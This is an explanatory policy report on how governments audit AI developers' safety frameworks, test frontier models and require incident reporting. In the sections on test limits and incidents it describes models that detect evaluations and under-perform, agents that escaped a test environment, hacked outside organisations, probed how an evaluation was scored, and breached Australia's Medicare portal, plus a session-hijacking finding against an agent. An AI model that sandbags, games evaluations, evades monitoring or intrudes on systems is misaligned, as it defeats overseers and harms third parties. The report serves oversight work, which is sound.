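For now, American law is the main legal constraint on a data centre in Frankfurt or Osaka that rents a thousand H200s to a Chinese AI company. The operator needs the US government's permission if it exceeds the limit, even if its owners, staff and chips have never been in the United States.

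## Auditing whether a developer follows its safety framework

California, New York and Illinois all require large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. From 2028, Illinois will also require them to hire an outside auditor to check each year whether they followed it.

### What a framework has to contain

The three states require frameworks to cover almost the same ten topics. A developer must describe how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics include outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to safety incidents, and the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to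 publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

None of the three laws sets the danger thresholds or the safeguards. The California and Illinois laws require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's financial regulator, which will administer the law, has broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so it may eventually explain how much detail is enough.

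All three states can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. But officials in California and New York have no routine way to find out about a breach. They would depend on an employee coming forward, an incident, or a contradiction in the developer's published documents.

### Hiring the auditor

Under the Illinois act, SB 315, the developer itself commissions the audit. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

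The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The state doesn't license or approve auditors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

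The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The developer can impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises, forbidding notes and copies, and requiring confidentiality. These rules make sense for a test report that explains how a model helped with a biological weapon, but they make the audit harder, because an auditor who can't copy a test log will struggle to compare it with other records or show it to a colleague.

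Levi et al. and Cooley describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole act, but the text published by the Illinois General Assembly limits it to section 10. That section covers the framework, the reports on new models, the regular summaries of risks from in-house use, and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor has to examine them only as far as the framework deals with them.

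### The report and its readers

The auditor's report must contain:

- a finding on whether the developer "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to implement them and given them enough power;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
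- the method, and the kind of information that the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the act doesn't define "internal controls". In accounting, the term means procedures that prevent or catch mistakes, such as a rule that two managers approve every large payment. An AI developer's equivalent might be software that blocks a model's release until the head of safety approves it.

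Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. According to DLA Piper, the act doesn't explicitly give officials the right to see the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General could probably get one during a lawsuit, but might not know there was a reason to sue without seeing the redacted passages.

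A developer that doesn't commission an audit, or that breaks its framework, can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. A thorough audit could plausibly cost more than $1 million, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for one. An audit report that finds a breach brings no automatic penalty, though it would give the Attorney General written evidence. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

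### A calendar for one developer

If a company has already trained a model above the compute threshold and had revenue of $700 million in 2026, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Files a disclosure statement with Illinois and pays its share of the costs; duties to report on new models, in-house risks and incidents begin |
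| Autumn 2027 | Runs a voluntary trial audit, as Levi and colleagues suggest |
| 1 January 2028 | Must have a published framework under Illinois law; annual audit duty begins |
| September 2028 | Auditor starts work |
| 1 December 2028 | Company receives the report |
| 31 December 2028 | Last day to publish the summary and redacted report and send the report to the state |
| 2029 | Commissions the second audit |
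| 30 June 2032 | Withdraws its last frontier model |
| 30 June 2037 | Can discard the full audit reports |

The company chose the September and December dates itself, because the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and doesn't define the period an audit covers. The framework duty and the audit duty begin on the same day, so an auditor who reported in January 2028 would have almost no compliance to test. Waiting until autumn gives the auditor more evidence. But a developer could hire an auditor promptly and let the work drag on, since the 30 days only start when the developer receives the report.

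A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029. It would need a safety framework immediately, and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

### How a vague framework passes

METR calls this a procedural audit, because the act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and not to release any model that scores above 60% until outside experts have tried and failed to break its safeguards. The auditor can ask for the test result, the experts' report and the release approval, and compare the dates. If a model scored 70% and the company released it on 3 March, but the experts didn't report until 9 March, the auditor has found a material deviation. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether 60% was a sensible limit or whether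 the test measures the danger.

Another company might promise to "consider" biological risks and take "appropriate" measures, and almost anything it did would comply. In *Show Your Work* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a phrase from an existing framework, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer could satisfy by asking nobody. The audit therefore penalises precise promises more than vague ones. Fines for breaking a framework already had this effect, and an annual audit strengthens it by making a breach more likely to be discovered.

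A developer can also relax its framework just before releasing a model that would have broken it. For example, it could raise the 60% limit to 80% on 1 March, release the model on 3 March and publish the change, with its reasons, on 30 March. This would meet the 30-day rule, and the auditor would find that the release complied with the framework then in force. Readers would learn about the change, but only after the release.

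The published report should help outsiders judge how thorough the auditor was. It would be a bad sign if the auditor relied mostly on interviews and policy documents instead of dated test records, or if nobody on the team had worked on model safety. It would also be a bad sign if the auditor found no violations of a framework full of words like "may" and "appropriate" and did not comment on the wording. A developer could hide some of these signs by redacting the section on methods, but it must describe and justify its redactions as far as confidentiality allows.

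### How New York lost its audit duty

New York was nearly the first to adopt an audit rule. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 5 March 2025. The original bill would have required developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year. They would also have had to tell the Attorney General how much they spent on computing power for training, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

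Legislators removed the audit requirement, along with protections for whistleblowers, before both chambers passed the bill that June. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. That same week, an expert group advising California recommended third-party audits, though California's law doesn't require them either.

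New York's legislature never passed the audit requirement, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the state "initially passed" it and dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Industry may well have had that influence. Governor Kathy Hochul's later rewrite weakened other parts of the bill. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes legislators negotiating some stronger measures back in, but the audit was not among them.

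A new bill would restore it in a stricter form than the Illinois version. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, the outside verifier would identify where a framework is too unclear to test and check whether the developer's redactions were justified and its public statements matched the findings. State officials could inspect the full report, and the verifier, instead of the developer, would publish the summary. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee on the same day.

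### Checks in other countries

| Jurisdiction | What the developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Publish and follow a framework, from 2028 | An auditor that the developer hires every year |
| California | Publish and follow a framework, since 2026 | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue |
| New York | Publish and follow a more detailed framework, from 2027 | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue |
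| EU (code of practice) | Write a framework, give it to the AI Office and follow it | The developer reviews its own compliance; the AI Office can enforce |
| South Korea | Manage the risks of covered high-performance systems and report the results | The science ministry |
| China | Assess the security of public services that can influence opinion, and file details of their algorithms | The developer or a firm it hires carries out the assessment; regulators review it |

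The EU has a demanding audit rule for large online platforms and search engines. Its Digital Services Act requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to what it audits in the previous 12 months, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The Illinois act sets neither limit.

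China requires similar audits for privacy. A company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must audit its compliance with data protection law at least once every two years, and the rules limit how many times in a row it can use the same outside firm. These audits would cover many large chatbot providers, but they have little to do with catastrophic risk.

Some countries ask for outside checks on particular uses of AI. Under South Korea's act, companies must try to get certification before they offer a high-impact system, such as one used in healthcare, but they don't have to obtain it. Cooley reports that Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. A developer could build a very powerful general-purpose model without falling under either rule.

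### What an ISO certificate can show

Companies can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified. A company seeking certification has to show an outside certifier that it has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects problems. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter check each year.

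The certificate is good evidence that a company has an organised process. But the standard applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI, from a frontier developer to a bank with a chatbot, and it sets no limit on a model's capabilities. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A developer could hold a valid certificate that covers its commercial chatbot service but not the research laboratory where its most capable models are.

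ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their staff need to know and how they stay impartial. It should make certificates more reliable, but even a competent certifier checks only what ISO/IEC 42001 requires. A certificate wouldn't replace the Illinois audit, because the Illinois auditor must report on compliance with the developer's own framework and the rest of section 10. The same evidence about management could be used for both the certification and the audit.

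### Who does the audits and who pays

KPMG estimates that only a few companies meet the state thresholds, so Illinois will probably need only a handful of audits a year. Large accounting firms know how to gather evidence and test controls but have fewer people who understand frontier model safety. Specialist testing organisations have the opposite problem. The most likely arrangement is probably a team drawn from both.

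A market this small creates a conflict of interest. A specialist auditor with three clients loses about a third of its income if one leaves, so it has a strong reason to avoid upsetting any of them. The ban on paying for a favourable result doesn't help much, because the developer can pay the full fee and still choose a different auditor next year.

Accounting firms can also have business ties to AI developers. In 2024, PwC agreed to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. The Illinois act doesn't define "financial interest in the other party", so it is unclear whether a firm could audit a developer whose products it resells.

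Financial auditing had a famous failure of this kind at the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after an accounting scandal. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit, required the partners leading an audit to rotate, put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Illinois has adopted none of these measures for AI audits.

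There is also experimental evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because measuring pollution is easier than judging a safety framework. Still, Illinois could try something similar fairly easily, since from 2027 it will collect fees from large frontier developers to run the act.

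### Whether Illinois moved too early

The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this argument weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and auditors can check whether a company kept its own promises without an agreed safety standard.

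The reply is convincing about safety standards but less convincing about auditing methods. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", American accountants' term for their established rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules help with evidence and independence, but don't cover how to audit a promise about biological risk. The act doesn't require any agency to write guidance on this, although the NYU centre suggests that the emergency management agency could issue some voluntarily.

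Critics also say the law favours some companies over others, according to the headline of Reed (2026), *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill, which may feed that suspicion. But only companies with revenue above $500 million have to pay for the audit, so it is hard to see how the requirement would protect them from smaller rivals.

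The law firm Cooley warns developers that regulators could use an audit report as a roadmap and that its findings could become evidence in court. It advises companies to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit process. If developers respond by sending sensitive safety discussions through their lawyers, or by writing less down, auditors would have less to examine.

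Supporters see the audit as a way to stop developers from being the only judges of their own conduct. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, quoted in the Daily Herald, said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability. That is a good argument for outside checks in general, but the Illinois version lets developers write the commitments they are audited against, choose the auditor and redact the result.

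Legislators still have time to change the rule in either direction. *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reports that technology lobbyists plan to seek changes before the act takes effect. Virginia has told its officials to study whether independent verifiers would work there. In Congress, the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would have had licensed verifiers judge whether a framework was adequate, making it much harder for a vague framework to pass.

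## Having outsiders test the model

The Illinois audit covers a developer's records, and none of the three state laws requires outsiders to test the model itself. According to METR, the laws require a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer that used none could therefore simply say so.

The EU's code of practice goes much further, setting out who should test a new frontier model, what the testers need and what the developer does with the results.

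### Choosing the evaluator

Under the European Commission's code, both the developer's own staff and outside evaluators test the model. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of testing models, and good information security. Few organisations know enough about both biological weapons and hacking, so a developer may have to hire several.

The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This doesn't seem to rule out paying the evaluator, but a small firm that gets most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet the definition.

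The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Scores would make it harder for a developer to pick a weak evaluator and call it qualified. The proposal isn't final, so for now developers make the first judgement about whether an evaluator is qualified.

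### Access, time and computing power

Evaluators often need a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If an evaluator asks the public version for help making a nerve agent and it refuses, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have helped. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, can show what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards. The evaluator still needs the public version to find out how hard those safeguards are to defeat.

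The code also lists deeper kinds of access that may be appropriate, including the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") and the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Evaluators should get relevant information about training data and earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers to help fix software faults, since a fault in the test software can make a model look less capable than it is.

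The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Another provision uses the same number as an example of how long a developer might leave open a public call for evaluators. If a company wants to release a model on 1 March 2027 and gives its evaluators the whole of February, it would have to open a 20-business-day call by 4 January. That schedule leaves no time to sign contracts or fix anything the evaluators find.

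A developer can't store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise it could train the model on the questions, and later scores would mean little.

Outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A developer could offer an ordinary user account for four weeks and argue that this was appropriate for the risk.

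The AI Office is considering "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January. The open questions include whether evaluators should see models that a developer uses only in-house, and on what grounds the developer could delay or redact their findings. Embedded evaluators would see much more, but they might come to depend on the goodwill of the people they work beside, so the AI Office suggests discussing rotation and cooling-off periods.

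### When a developer can do without outsiders

A developer doesn't need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The developer must also know the reference model well, which usually means having made it.

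The reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment, but a model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can qualify without one if there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This concession matters less as models improve, since a new frontier model will rarely score as low as one from mid-2025. The exception is most useful for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested.

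The other exception is for a developer that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It may go ahead, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

METR summarises the code as calling for external evaluators to assess each new frontier model, and then to reassess a developer's most capable models at least every six months. The six-month interval comes from the rules on updating the model's safety report, which must be based on a full risk assessment. Developers can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk.

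### The report and a bad result

The developer must send the AI Office a report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report includes the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from the outside evaluators. The developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the evaluators influenced that decision. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version on time and the full report up to 15 business days late. Officials may therefore not see the full results until the model already has millions of users.

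Suppose the evaluators find a way round a model's biological safeguards two weeks before release. The developer compares the finding with the risk limits in its own framework. If the risk is unacceptable, it must hold back or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. But the evaluators can't veto the release, so a developer that disagrees with them can go ahead if it can justify the decision to the AI Office.

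Testing should continue after release. The code requires developers to give enough outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarly-safe exception applies. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

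### The Commission's power to test a model

The AI Office doesn't have to rely on evaluators chosen by the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. There are two grounds:

- to check whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, if the information it has already supplied is insufficient;
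- to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel.

Under the first ground, testing comes later, because officials normally begin by requesting documents under the European Commission's *Article 91*. The second ground doesn't depend on a document request, so officials could use it sooner in an urgent case. Under both grounds, the AI Office must first consult the board of member-state representatives.

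The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it, up to the level the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests.

When the Commission appoints experts, it has to consider any contracts they had with the developer, or with any other developer, in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude anyone. The rule protects independence but could shrink an already small field, because the people with the most recent experience of testing frontier models often got it by working for developers.

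The EU's powers to inspect AI models and block their market access took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that a developer can be fined for refusing access. Refusal could therefore cost a company with annual turnover of €20 billion as much as €600 million.

The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 92 yet. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman pointed out that the Commission could evaluate models. By 24 November it was still gathering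 information, and three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, were urging it in an open letter to move on to evaluations. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, according to the summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The first evaluation could raise the difficult legal question of whether the Commission has authority over testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment, and an Anthropic model had got into three organisations without authorisation. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority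 (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

If they are right, the Commission might also be unable to demand access to a model in development, although Stan says the new power covers models before release. For models intended for sale in the EU, the Commission can reasonably reply that its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run. No court has settled the question.

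### Government testers in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, also needs developers' consent to test their models. Neither body can force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

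Voluntary testing can still be useful. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with a method of hijacking the agent, the testers could take control of a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses. It probably found more than a tester with an ordinary account would have, because it had access to versions with some safeguards switched off and to unpublished details of how the safeguards worked.

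The two institutes' results from July 2026 show how much test design matters. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, the closed models ran without their safeguards, so their high scores measure what an attacker could do after bypassing those safeguards, which is harder than getting an account. Safeguards are less of an obstacle with an open-weight model like Kimi K3, because anyone who downloads it can try to train them away.

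Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If each attempt is independent, Kimi K3's one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate of about 0.3% to 45%, at 95% confidence. Six in ten, at the lower end of the strongest closed models' results, is consistent with 26% to 88%. The results are still strong evidence that all these models can sometimes complete the attack.

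### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that added a second American route for testing models before release. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The benchmarks measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".

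A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. These organisations get the model early, partly so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. This early release may come well before the public one.

By its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval. A developer can decline to take part, and the order gives officials no power to block a model's release. According to PBS, Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier text and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

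The main complaint is secrecy. The framework was due on 1 August and appeared to be late. The White House later said it had been finished on time, but didn't disclose its contents or name the reviewers, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). MLex (2026) reported in September that the administration was being criticized for keeping the details private.

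There are good reasons to classify the test questions, since developers could train on them and some might reveal hacking methods that the NSA wants to keep secret. There is much less reason to keep the public from knowing which agencies review a model, roughly what threshold they use, or what happens when a model passes it. Without that information, a hospital choosing an AI product can't tell whether to give any weight to a government review of the underlying model.

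Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary scheme with compulsory NSA review, backed by penalties. Developers could no longer simply decline to take part, but the bill wouldn't by itself make the results public.

California has taken a more open approach. In September its governor approved SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. MLex describes these laws as infrastructure for future requirements. BSA, a software trade group, objects that California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own.

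### China's assessment before release

China requires public services that can influence opinion to complete a security assessment before launch. The provider files the results with the local office of the internet regulator, whose officials can question the model themselves.

A technical document from 2024 describes the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, commercial violations and infringement of people's rights. The provider then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit discourages providers from passing by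 making the model refuse everything.

These numerical limits are clearer than anything in the EU code, and a provider that fails can't lawfully launch. But they mostly apply to a chatbot's answers. A model could pass and still be very good at attacking computer networks, so a European regulator can learn little from a Chinese filing about the risks the EU code covers.

| Scheme | Who tests | Compulsory? | Main subject |
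|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluators that the developer chooses | For signatories, with exceptions | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | AI Office or its experts | Yes, once the Commission requests access | Compliance or systemic risk |
| CAISI | US government | No | Cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | No | Security risks, including cyber and biological |
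| June 2026 US order | US government, using NSA benchmarks | No | Cyberattacks |
| China's filing system | The provider or a firm it hires, then officials | Yes, for covered public services | Mainly content |

### How much a test can prove

A dangerous ability is easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Breaking into a practice network shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators gave it poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions. The EU code requires evaluators to work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would.

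A model may also recognise a test. The code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and under-performing. This is especially troublesome for tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those:

0.02 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.002

The evaluators would see misbehaviour in 0.2% of tests, or about two in 1,000 instead of 20. Running 10,000 tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model that classifies its task as an exercise may attack a system it would otherwise leave alone.

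Evaluators can try to reduce the problem by making tests look more like real work, reading the model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test, or training it briefly on similar tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. These methods need deeper access, which developers are often reluctant to give, and none is certain to work. For example, a model may suspect a test without writing this in its chain of thought. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

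OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation in August 2026 found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This is good evidence that some models pay attention to the test itself, and that evaluators have to secure the test environment as well as design the questions.

A developer can still use an imperfect test if it leaves enough room for error. The EU code requires a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model. For example, a developer might set a limit of 60% on a hacking test and have a model that scores 50%. If the developer thinks better tools could add 15 points, it should treat the score as 65% and hold the model back. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, so a developer that allowed only five points could release the same model.

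## Reporting serious incidents to governments

Evaluators will miss some dangerous behaviour however well they test, and a government can't order a model's withdrawal over an incident it doesn't know about. The developer often has the only detailed record of what its model did. Officials need that record to judge whether one customer misused the model or every copy has the same fault, and therefore whether withdrawing it would help.

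| Rules | What counts as an incident | Who gets the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York (from 2027) | Same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois (from 2027) | Same | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| All three states | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
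| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Same | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | Same | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days |
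| China (generative AI) | Illegal content, or illegal use by a customer | The responsible regulator | Promptly |
| China (network security) | A serious incident on the company's own network | Provincial internet regulator, for most companies | 4 hours, for most companies |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | No separate list of reportable incidents | Science ministry, which receives the results of the developer's risk management | None for a particular incident |

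### What counts as an incident

The three states use the same definition, which appears in the California text reproduced by AGORA and in the Illinois General Assembly's version of SB 315. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
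- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The state laws require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone is hurt, even if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. The EU code requires the developer to report the same theft within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

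China's Interim Measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and tell the regulator. Separate network security rules, in force since November 2025, give most companies four hours to report incidents such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data, and give operators of critical infrastructure one hour. The network security rules apply to whoever runs the affected network, so if a Chinese company's agent broke into another company's system, the victim might have to report it while the developer did not.

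South Korea's act requires developers of covered high-performance systems to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents. A separate Korean law requires online services to report intrusions into their own systems within 24 hours.

### When the clock starts

California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Illinois also uses reasonable belief. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor had proposed following California, but legislators negotiated the stricter rule. It describes California's duty to report as applying only once an incident has definitely taken place.

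The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose an engineer finds logs at 9 a.m. on 1 March that strongly suggest a critical safety incident, and the company confirms the incident on 10 March. New York and Illinois would expect a report by 9 a.m. on 4 March. On Route Fifty's reading, the California deadline would be 25 March, three weeks later.

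In the EU, the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If a grid operator tells a developer on 20 March that its model contributed to a serious power failure on 1 March, the first report is due by 22 March.

Follow-up is optional in the three states, where a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. Under the EU code, a developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. A regulator deciding whether to lift a restriction on a model would find these details much more useful than the "short and plain statement" that the states ask for.

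All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that rarely checks its logs effectively gets more time to report. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to track incidents and tell customers how to report them. The state laws require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but set no standard for how well they must do it.

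### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and was researching medical spending. It turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency.

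- **19 June:** The agent breached the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, following a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff found the email, about 35 hours after it arrived.
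- **15 September:** They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

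OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the breach. It took up to 54 days to document the breach and at least 29 more to report it. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the notice forward by almost four weeks, to 57 days after the breach. For Australia to have been told earlier than that, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents better as well as report faster.

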